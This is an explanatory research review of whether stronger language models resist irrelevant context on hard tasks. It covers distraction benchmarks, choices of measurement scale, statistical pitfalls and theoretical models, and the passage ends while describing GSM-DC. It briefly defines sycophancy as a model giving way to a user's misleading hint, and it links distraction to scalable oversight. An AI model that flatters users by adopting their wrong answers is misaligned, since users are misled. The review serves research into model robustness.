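# Whether more capable language models resist irrelevant context on hard tasks as well as on easy ones

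## What distraction by irrelevant context is and how it is measured

Everything in a large language model's input can affect each token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces. The input often includes irrelevant context, which is material that has no bearing on the task and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Examples are a search result about another company, an old message in a long conversation, or a number left over from an earlier calculation. A distractor is one piece of irrelevant context, such as a sentence, a number, or a document. A model's distractibility is how much its answers change when irrelevant context is added to the input.

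To measure distraction, researchers give a model the same questions with and without a distractor. The share of correct answers without the distractor is the model's clean accuracy, and the share with it is usually lower. Larger and newer models often lose less accuracy, but most of the evidence for this comes from school arithmetic and other tasks that these models already solve almost without error. Whether the improvement carries over to tasks that the models still find hard is a separate question. It is hard to answer because the common ways of expressing a drop in accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

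### Kinds of distractor and kinds of capability

Distractors come in three broad kinds, the simplest of which is unrelated text. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Although the added sentence doesn't mention another capital, it lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin", before conversion to a probability, by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

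An anchor is an irrelevant number that comes before an estimation question. A prompt might mention a house numbered 900 and then ask for the length of the Rhine in kilometres. If the estimates rise and fall with the house number, the model is anchoring.

Misleading hints point to a wrong answer or assert something false. In the same experiment on Germany, the statement "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the figure for "Berlin" by 2.6. Someone who did not know the capital would have some reason to believe this hint, whereas unrelated text, such as a statement that computers are useful, gives nobody a reason to change their answer. This difference matters when judging a model. Giving way to a hint that is the user's own opinion is usually called sycophancy.

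Capability also grows in several ways. Developers can make a model larger by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They can improve its post-training, the stage after pretraining in which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning shape how the model responds. They can train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. Anyone running a finished model can also use more test-time compute on a question, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and taking a vote. A new commercial model usually differs from the last one in several of these ways at once, so comparing two products seldom isolates the effect of any one.

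### GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp

Researchers knew by 2017 that a distracting sentence could mislead question-answering systems. The test that shaped how this is now studied is GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), introduced by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age now, which is 24. The added sentence concerns the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They varied the topic, the names and the size of the numbers to produce 58,052 variants, and used a sample of 4,000.

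OpenAI's code-davinci-002, given one worked example of step-by-step reasoning, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants, but it solved every variant for only 6 of the 100 problems. Distracting sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones (63.1% against 80.7% correct). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy on the variants to 77.8%.

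The study also included early versions of two capability comparisons. Taking a majority vote over 20 sampled answers, a simple use of test-time compute, raised accuracy on the variants from 72.4% to 88.1%, but accuracy on the clean problems only from 95.0% to 96.0%. The post-training comparison was less clear. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback to follow instructions, fell only from 80.0% on the clean problems to 68.4% on the variants, but with some prompts it solved fewer problems consistently than code-davinci-002 did.

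GSM-IC provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty. Its selection rule made the problems easy, and the prompt that solved 95.0% of them solved about 60% of the wider pool. Within that narrow range, the model did not clearly do worse on longer problems. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, it solved 73.5% of the two-step variants and 70.8% of the longer ones. With a prompt that made it break each problem into sub-questions first, it solved 74.9% of the two-step variants and 81.5% of the longer ones.

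In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They then created GSM-NoOp by adding clauses that look relevant but call for no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the whole test, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for the reasoning model o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

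That reading has not held up well. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) rebuilt the test with distractors that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote following the same recipe. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each distractor was irrelevant, and passed only 117 of 945. Many of the rest could reasonably have changed the answer, such as a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets had been reclassified as two-pointers. The 2024 drops reappeared on the unchecked set. On the 117 checked questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

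GPT-4o is the same model that lost 32 points in the Apple study, so its recovery is due to the choice of distractors, not greater capability. However, a filter that removes ambiguous clauses probably also removes the most tempting ones, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. A more lenient checker kept 36% of the distractors, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. At the least, anyone who reports a large drop now has to show that the added material was irrelevant.

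### Three rival answers

Neither test combines distractors with a wide range of difficulty, so both leave open what happens as tasks get harder. Three answers compete.

- Gains are equal at all difficulties. Whatever makes a model more capable reduces its distractibility by the same amount on hard tasks as on easy ones, and tests on easy tasks are then a fair guide to the rest.
- Gains are confined to easy tasks. Distractibility falls where the model has mastered the task and stays about where it was on tasks that the model still often fails, so easy tests overstate how robust the model is.
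- On some tasks capability makes distraction worse, and the stronger model loses more than the weaker one. This can be true alongside either of the other answers, since it concerns only some tasks.

Some results leave open the possibility that greater capability makes models more vulnerable to distraction. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that resembled the question made reasoning models write more and answer worse. The distractors' length did not explain the extra writing; the models seem to have treated the similar material as informative and worked through it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Most models handled 32 of them. Beyond that, results did not track model size or reasoning training: phi4-reasoning:plus stayed at 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, while deepseek-r1:14b, also a reasoning model, dropped to 65% with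 64. However, the deduction's length stayed fixed, so the experiment varied the amount of distraction but not the difficulty of the reasoning.

Resistance to irrelevant context matters on hard tasks because people are least able to check the answers to them. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes it formally. People want an AI to compute a function that it can compute easily and they cannot, so they are unsure how to train for it or how to confirm that a trained system computes it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. For any one law, most of those pages are presumably irrelevant context. If an irrelevant passage changes the answer, the reviewer sees only a yes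 or a no and would have to read the records to find the mistake. Better human judgement is of limited help, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), and it is unclear whether the proposed schemes for breaking such work into checkable pieces succeed on open-ended research. People who rely on a model for this kind of work are therefore trusting, in part, that its robustness on tasks they can check extends to tasks they can't.

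### Absolute drop, relative drop and log-odds shift

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy with the distractor, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by clean accuracy, or the net share of correct answers the model loses.

The log-odds shift is the log-odds of a correct answer with the distractor minus the log-odds without it, so a negative shift means the distractor lowered accuracy. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)). A model at 50% has log-odds of 0, a model at 95% has about 2.9, and a model at 10% has about −2.2. A shift of −1 divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the model's accuracy without the distractor.

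Here is what a shift of −1 does to three tasks.

| Clean accuracy | With distractor | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 8% | −1 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 points | 46% | −1 |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points | 61% | −1 |

The distractor lowers accuracy by the most percentage points on the middle task and the fewest on the hardest. The relative drop in accuracy is largest on the hardest task and smallest on the easiest, while the drop in log-odds is the same for all three. The relative increase in error rate ranks the tasks differently again. It is largest on the easiest task, where the error rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, two and a half times as high, while on the hardest it rises only from 90% to 96%.

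The same rows can also represent two models on one task. The smaller model solves 50% of the questions and the larger solves 95%, and a distractor lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 for both. Accuracy falls by 23 points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger. Measured in points alone, the larger model looks about three times as resistant, but only because the task is easier for it.

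The three measures also give conflicting results on published data. The next table applies them to four of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested. The clean score is accuracy on the templates without the extra clause.

| Model | Clean | GSM-NoOp | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2b | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.5 points | 43% | −0.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 points | 78% | −2.9 |
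| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points | 34% | −2.4 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 points | 17% | −1.3 |

Gemma2b, a very small Google model, loses by far the fewest points, mostly because its clean accuracy was already so low. It is more distractible than GPT-4o when measured by relative drop, but much less distractible when measured by log-odds shift. Only the comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview doesn't depend on the choice of measure, since the two start from nearly the same clean accuracy and o1-preview does better on all three measures.

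Some papers report the relative drop in accuracy, others report the drop in percentage points, and some leave it unclear which they mean. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran et al., 2025) reports an average relative drop of about 26% on maths problems with irrelevant numbers. The drop of "up to 65%" in the abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* looks relative but matches Phi-3-mini's drop in percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. The relative drop between those scores is 78%.

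The case for log-odds comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring exams, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), so the log-odds of success are θ − β. If a distractor lowers the log-odds by δ, subtracting the clean log-odds from the distracted log-odds cancels the difficulty and leaves −δ. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to compare a model's performance on one question in two languages. For distraction, the cancellation provides a neutral starting point in which equal harm means an equal δ, however hard the question.

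A distractor need not behave like that. Suppose a misleading hint replaces the model's answer with a wrong one one time in five, whatever the question. Accuracy then falls from 95% to 76%, from 50% to 40% and from 10% to 8%. The relative drop is always 20%, but the log-odds shift goes from −1.8 on the easiest task to −0.2 on the hardest. Psychologists have long known that two factors can act independently on one scale and appear to interact on another. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* works through this point for people's tendency to believe repeated statements.

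The choice of scale can therefore affect whether robustness appears to extend to hard tasks. Suppose a more capable model halves the harm from a distractor on every task, from a shift of −2 to −1 in log-odds, and clean accuracy is held fixed for simplicity. This saves about 15 percentage points on a task with 95% clean accuracy, but only a little over 2 on a task with 10%. The gain is equal at all difficulties in log-odds but looks confined to easy tasks in percentage points. A claim about whether robustness extends to hard tasks means little unless readers know which measure it uses, so the safest practice is to publish accuracy with and without the distractor, which lets readers calculate all three measures.

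Log-odds shifts computed from average scores can also understate the change on individual questions. Suppose a model gets half of a test's questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A log-odds shift of −1 on every question lowers the overall score from 52.5% to 45.7%, but the shift computed from those two scores is only −0.27. Log-odds shifts are most trustworthy when they come from a statistical model that gives every question its own baseline. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this approach for the part of the Apple study that changed names and numbers, but not for GSM-NoOp. Only 8 of 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The 5,000 questions came from just 100 templates, and variants of the same template are far from independent evidence.

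Image recognition researchers encountered the confusion between accuracy and robustness some years earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on standard and altered image sets and found that much of the apparent robustness was just higher accuracy on the standard images. They proposed measuring "effective robustness", which is how far a model's accuracy on the altered images exceeds what its accuracy on the standard images would predict. The prediction comes from a trend fitted to many ordinary models. Both they and *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) fitted this trend on the log-odds scale, where it was nearly a straight line. The method also suits distractors if there are enough models to fit the trend.

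### Floors and ceilings

No measure of distraction works well when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, say ceiling and floor effects occur when a test is so easy or so hard that a substantial share of test-takers get the highest or lowest possible score. A model that already fails every question cannot score lower when a distractor is added. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

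A distractor's effect is easy to miss when a model's accuracy is near 100%. If a distractor cuts a model's true chance of success on a question from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds shift by −2.3, about as much as GPT-4o's did on GSM-NoOp. But with ten attempts in each condition, the model will most likely score ten out of ten both times, and the experimenter will record no effect. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts have to add a small correction, which then largely determines the result. A simulation study, *Robustness of statistical methods*, found that real differences between groups shrink towards zero near a floor or ceiling even after a log-odds transformation.

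These effects can involve a large share of a benchmark's questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, ten times each on successive versions of two small open models. The share of questions that were always right or always wrong in both versions was 52% for the two Llama models and 67% for the two Qwen models. Such questions reveal almost nothing about distraction, and a test made up mostly of them will make nearly any model look steady.

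### Two senses of "hard"

Task difficulty can be structural or model-relative. Structural difficulty comes from features of the task itself, such as the number of reasoning steps, the length of a proof, or the number of quantities to track. Model-relative difficulty is how often a given model gets the task wrong with no distractor present.

The Apple study shows how far a problem's structural difficulty can diverge from its difficulty for a particular model. Besides the distractor test, Mirzadeh and colleagues made their templates structurally harder by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a further discount on a phone bill. With two extra clauses, the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell from 80.7% to 37.5%, while that of o1-preview, a reasoning model, went from 92.7% to 94.0%. A study that grades difficulty by structure alone could therefore report that o1-preview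 stays robust on hard problems without having tested it on problems that were hard for it.

Structure is also an unreliable guide to how difficult a question is for models in general. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks to give each question a difficulty score based on the models' successes and failures. They then compared these scores with features that people use to judge difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated moderately with difficulty on GSM8K (0.49) but hardly at all on MATH, a set of competition problems (−0.08). Longer answers tended to go with harder questions on MATH (0.56) and with slightly easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

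Structural difficulty lets an experimenter give every model the same questions and add steps one at a time, which makes cause and effect easier to trace. Model-relative difficulty suits tests of whether a model stays robust on questions that are hard for it, though the hard questions then differ from model to model. Neither definition measures how hard an answer is for people to check, since a long calculation may be trivial for a model and tedious for its supervisor. The cases that ought to cause most concern are those where a question is hard for the model and nobody checks the answer.

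### Sorting questions by noisy scores

Models usually answer with some randomness, so a single run is a noisy measure of how hard a question is for that model. This can mislead researchers who run a model once without distractors, label the questions it got right easy and the others hard, then add distractors and compare the two groups.

Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, so all are equally hard for it. Questions are labeled "easy" if the model gets them right in one run without a distractor and "hard" if it gets them wrong, which puts about 500 in each group. In a second run without a distractor, accuracy falls from 100% to about 50% on the easy group and rises from 0% to about 50% on the hard group. A distractor with a shift of −1 harms every question equally, but compared with the first run, accuracy seems to fall by 73 points on the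 easy group and rise by 27 on the hard group.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme first readings to be followed by more ordinary ones. The calculation adds to the effect because the clean score is used both to sort the questions and to compute the drop. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a guide for medical researchers, describes this overlap as mathematical coupling, which produces a correlation between starting value and change.

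Cacioli's data show the pattern on a large scale, without any distractors. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 163 of the 454 questions with the lowest starting accuracy reliably improved and none got worse. Among the 187 with the highest starting accuracy, 105 got worse and none improved. Ten runs per question had already removed much of the noise, and part of the asymmetry arises because a score near zero has little room to fall. Comparisons based on single runs missed 42% of the questions whose accuracy had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable.

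GSM-IC may have a mild form of the same bias. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that some method had already solved, so part of the fall from 95.0% could come from any change in wording, distracting or not. Adding a third condition with a harmless rewording would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of distraction.

The general remedy is a comparison group, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends for medical programmes. For language models, this means a second set of clean runs. The experimenter sorts the questions with one set and measures the drop from the other, so that a lucky first run is not mistaken for an easy question. This requires few extra runs, since Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90.

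## Theoretical reasons why robustness might or might not hold on harder tasks

A distractor might do more harm on a hard task because the model is less sure of its answer, or because a long task gives the distractor more chances to cause an error. A larger model might also be harmed more than a small one if it picks up more of everything in its input, relevant or not. Each of these three ideas has a simple mathematical version. These versions are not realistic descriptions of a language model, but experiments can test their predictions.

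### Weighting by uncertainty

Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity. Before it sees any distractor, its belief centres on 40 with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The prompt then mentions an unrelated 80, and the model mistakes this number for a noisy measurement of the quantity, with standard deviation τ. The standard statistical rule for combining two noisy estimates weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The cue then gets the weight

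w = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

and the answer moves from 40 to 40 + w × (80 − 40).

With τ = 20, a confident model (σ = 5) gives the cue a weight of 0.06, and its answer moves by about 2.4. An unsure model (σ = 20) gives it a weight of 0.5, and its answer moves by 20. A model that classified the number as irrelevant would treat it as infinitely unreliable, so its answer would not move, however unsure it was. In this account, distraction always starts with a mistake about relevance, and uncertainty determines how far that mistake moves the answer.

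Greater capability can change σ or τ. Knowledge lowers σ, but only on topics the model has learned about. If training cuts σ from 20 to 5 on one topic, the shift there falls from 20 to 2.4, but the shift stays at 20 on a topic the training didn't cover. That would limit the gains to easy tasks. Better judgement of relevance raises τ, possibly on every question. The table shows what happens when τ doubles.

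| Spread of belief (σ) | Shift with τ = 20 | Shift with τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 | 38.5 | 34.5 |

Doubling τ divides w/(1 − w) by four in every row, because that ratio equals σ²/τ². But the cue's effect on the answer falls by 12 in the middle row and by only 4 in the bottom one. The cue still affects a model with almost no idea of the answer nearly as much as before, unless the model learns to disregard it altogether.

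An experimenter can tell the two kinds of gain apart by estimating σ from the spread of repeated answers without the distractor, then calculating τ from how far the distractor shifts the answer. If a model with σ = 20 moves by 8, w is 0.2 and τ must be 40. If a newer model has a higher τ at every level of σ, it is better at judging relevance. If only σ has fallen, the model has just learned more about the test questions. The estimate of σ is rough, since sampling settings and post-training can narrow the spread of a model's answers without adding knowledge.

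Knowledge and judgement may not be as separate as they are in the formula. In a task from *Setting up for failure* (2025), an observer locates a sound using a visual cue that may or may not come from the same place. The ideal observer allows for both possibilities, and relies less on the cue the more likely it is to have a separate source. To an observer who has a precise idea of where the sound came from, a distant cue looks probably unrelated, but an observer who is unsure of the location cannot rule it out. If recognising irrelevant material also takes knowledge of the subject, τ will improve mostly where the model has learned something, which makes a uniform gain less likely.

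The spread σ measures confidence, not correctness. A question is hard for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, yet the formula predicts that the model will resist the cue. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman reported this pattern for anchors.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the same reasoning leads to a different prediction. Bayes' rule adds the strength of each piece of evidence to the log-odds, so a cue of a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether the model was sure or unsure. An unsure model still changes its answer more often, because the same shift lowers the probability of its answer by more percentage points near 50% than near 95%.

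Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this additive rule on four small models that take both text and images. They paired each question with a passage and a picture that supported different answers, such as a grey sky in the text and a blue one in the photograph. They then degraded the passage by replacing words and the picture by blurring it. With one fitted weight for text and one for images, the rule explained 80% to 86% of the variance in log-odds for three models and 69% for the fourth, on combinations of damage held out from the fitting. Letting the influence of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence barely improved the predictions. The result supports the additive rule, but both sources were relevant to the question, so it does not show how much weight models give to irrelevant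 material.

Other evidence for the account is mixed. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, found a link between how familiar a model should be with a person or place and how easily context sways its answers about them. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models estimation tasks such as judging the straight-line distance between the two ends of a maze path. More accurate models generally adjusted their weights in closer agreement with Bayesian theory. But GPT-5 Mini, which was almost perfect when given only a written description of the maze, gave too much weight to a less informative picture when it had both, so low uncertainty about the answer evidently does not guarantee a low weight for a poor cue. A single fixed τ is also too simple. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025),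 in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that models' performance varied with how irrelevant the evidence was, and that models followed Bayesian theory when updating on true evidence but not consistently on other kinds.

The account would be in serious trouble if irrelevant cues at the same distance from the model's belief moved confident and unsure answers equally.

### Compounding over steps

Hard tasks are often long, and over many steps a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failure. Suppose an irrelevant passage has a 2% chance of derailing the model at each step, and one derailed step ruins the answer. The model then gets through t steps with probability 0.98^t. The table compares the resulting failure rates with those of a model that is half as likely to be derailed at each step.

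| Steps | Failures at 2% per step | Failures at 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 86.6% |

Halving the per-step rate lowers the failure rate by 2 percentage points on the two-step task and by 24 on the fifty-step task. In this example, the gain in robustness carries over fully to the longer task, yet the more robust model still fails there about 20 times as often as on the short one. A test made of short tasks therefore understates both the failure rate on long tasks and the improvement in it. Such a test also needs more than 1,000 questions per model to reliably distinguish a 4% failure rate from a 2% one (80% power at the usual 5% significance level), compared with about 65 for the fifty-step task.

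The relative drop in accuracy suits this account because dividing accuracy with the distractor by clean accuracy cancels out failures unrelated to the distractor. The relative drop is 4% at two steps and 64% at fifty, whatever the clean accuracy.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps a model can complete half the time. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the chance of getting one step right, so raising p from 98% to 99% doubles the length from about 34 steps to 69. They noted that the formula assumes steps succeed independently at a constant rate and the model never corrects itself.

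Their own experiments contradicted the constant rate. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared identical opening steps in shorter and longer versions of a task, using two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower when the task was twice as long, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the loss. If distraction also gets worse as a task goes on, a rate measured on short tasks will underestimate failures on long ones.

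Dependence between steps can also lower the failure rate on long tasks. Suppose a distractor has a 4% chance of derailing a model at each step in half of its runs, and never derails it in the other half. The average is still 2% per step, and two-step tasks still fail about 4% of the time, but fifty-step tasks fail only 44% of the time because the derailments are concentrated in the same runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports such clustering in reasoning traces, where the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistaken one.

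Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked software tasks and found that success on one task was far from independent of success on the others. Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. They suggest that a model that can handle the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step.

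Plotting success against task length can't show whether the failure rate stays constant or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant failure rate per minute of the time a human would need, as a baseline for measuring departures. A year later he concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that tasks with constant failure rates could produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. A cleaner experiment on distraction would put the same steps into short and long tasks, with and without the distractor, and score each step.

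A model can also lower its failure rate by correcting itself. If it repairs a share r of its derailments before they affect the answer, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 2% × (1 − r). Repairing nine in ten lowers the failure rate on the fifty-step task to about 10%. A model that checks its work well could therefore stay robust on very long tasks.

It is doubtful that models correct themselves that well, though much of the evidence comes from older models. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. When asked to judge reasoning about an unrelated question, the large models almost always recognised it as irrelevant. But when the researchers planted the same material at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy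 collapsed. After short irrelevant openings, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, which was more inclined to continue the irrelevant reasoning. Because the irrelevant reasoning is already there when the model starts, this method tests only whether the model can recover from it.

The mistakes that stronger models still make may also be harder for them to fix. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, which was 94% accurate, corrected 16.7%. One explanation is that the strong model's few errors were on the hardest questions. If so, self-correction would help least on those questions.

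Agents can also fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI annotator to read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes.

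Compounding also assumes that the distractor can cause an error at every step. Some distractors can't. A remark that five kiwis were smaller than average can mislead a model only when it adds up the kiwis, however long the rest of the problem is. The compounding account would be wrong if the relative drop in accuracy stayed the same as steps were added, even for distractors that could interfere with any step.

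### Larger models that cover more features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about model size. (This is a different Shi from the one in the GSM-IC study.) They analysed in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from labelled examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

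In their simpler setting, each example is a list of numerical features and a label equal to a weighted sum of those features. The weights differ from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The model is a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one part of its input to another, with the usual nonlinear parts removed. Its size, r, is the number of independent directions in the features that it can use (formally, the rank of its attention matrix). The best model of size r uses the r directions along which the features vary most and ignores the rest. A larger model uses those directions too, and adds ones along which the features vary less.

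Let M be the number of examples in the prompt and v the variance of random noise in their labels. Let A be the variance in the true labels that comes from directions the model covers, and B the variance from directions it misses. If the model trained on long enough prompts, its expected squared error is about

B + [(r + 1)A + rB + rv]/M.

The first B is the signal that the model cannot capture, which shrinks as the model grows. The label noise that the model fits is rv/M, and it increases in proportion to the model's size. The worked case below has 16 examples, a total signal of 1 and, in the last column, label noise of 1.

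| Task | Model size (r) | Error without label noise | Error with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the top 2 directions | 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Signal in the top 2 directions | 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Signal split evenly between the top 2 and the next 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Signal split evenly between the top 2 and the next 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

On both tasks, label noise adds twice as much error to the larger model as to the smaller one. The larger model is also worse overall on the simpler task, because its extra directions carry no useful information. It is better overall on the task that depends on less prominent features, because covering those features removes more error than the noise adds. So if harder tasks are those that rely more on such features, the larger model is more distractible at every difficulty but less accurate overall only on easy tasks.

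The other setting gives a similar result for a nonlinear problem. Each label is the product of two hidden features that are either +1 or −1 (a parity task), and model size is the number of attention heads. If 4 of 64 features are important, a model with 6 heads learns those 4, and a model with 14 heads learns all 64. On tasks built on the important features, both models capture the useful signal, but the smaller one picks up three-sevenths as much noise.

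According to Shi, Wei and colleagues, the larger model is less robust only if it learned features in training that are useless for the task and the prompt also contains noise. If either condition is missing, the two models are equally robust.

Their experiments on trained models support only part of the argument. They gave Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 16 labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and swapped a growing share of the labels. The large models' accuracy fell steeply while the small models' stayed roughly flat. But swapped labels are not irrelevant context. A model that sees every positive review marked "negative" has good reason to conclude that the task has changed, so the large models may simply have been better at learning from the examples. In a second test, which was closer to distraction, they attached irrelevant sentences from GSM-IC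 to film reviews and found that a 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while a 70-billion-parameter one attended to both. That test measured attention, and a model can attend to a sentence without changing its answer.

The mathematics may not carry over to trained language models. The regression model uses the same directions for every prompt, whereas a trained language model has many layers and can weight parts of the input according to the question. The analysis also leaves out instruction tuning and written reasoning, either of which could help a model ignore irrelevant material. Even some simplified models are robust to noise. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (2024) proves that a restricted attention model can tolerate swapped labels in its prompt without having seen any in training, although it does not compare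 model sizes.

The fairest test would compare models of different sizes, trained on the same data, on tasks that even the smallest can do. If irrelevant material reduced the larger models' accuracy no more than the smaller models', the theory would have failed under the conditions most favorable to it.

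## Synthetic problems in which difficulty and distractors are set separately

If errors compound over steps, a distractor should do more damage as a task gets longer. Ordinary test questions are a poor way to check this, because a harder question usually differs from an easier one in topic, wording and length as well. A program that writes its own problems can change the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors separately. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built such a program for arithmetic word problems and called the result GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). (This is a different Yang from the one in the study of unhelpful thoughts.)

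### How GSM-DC builds and marks a problem

The program generates a dependency graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, so a solver can always work the quantities out in some order. The program then picks a solution path, which contains only the quantities needed to answer the question. The number of steps on the path sets the problem's structural difficulty.

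One example has a three-step path. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, and the question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. All arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. There are 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, and 4 × 4 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is 1.

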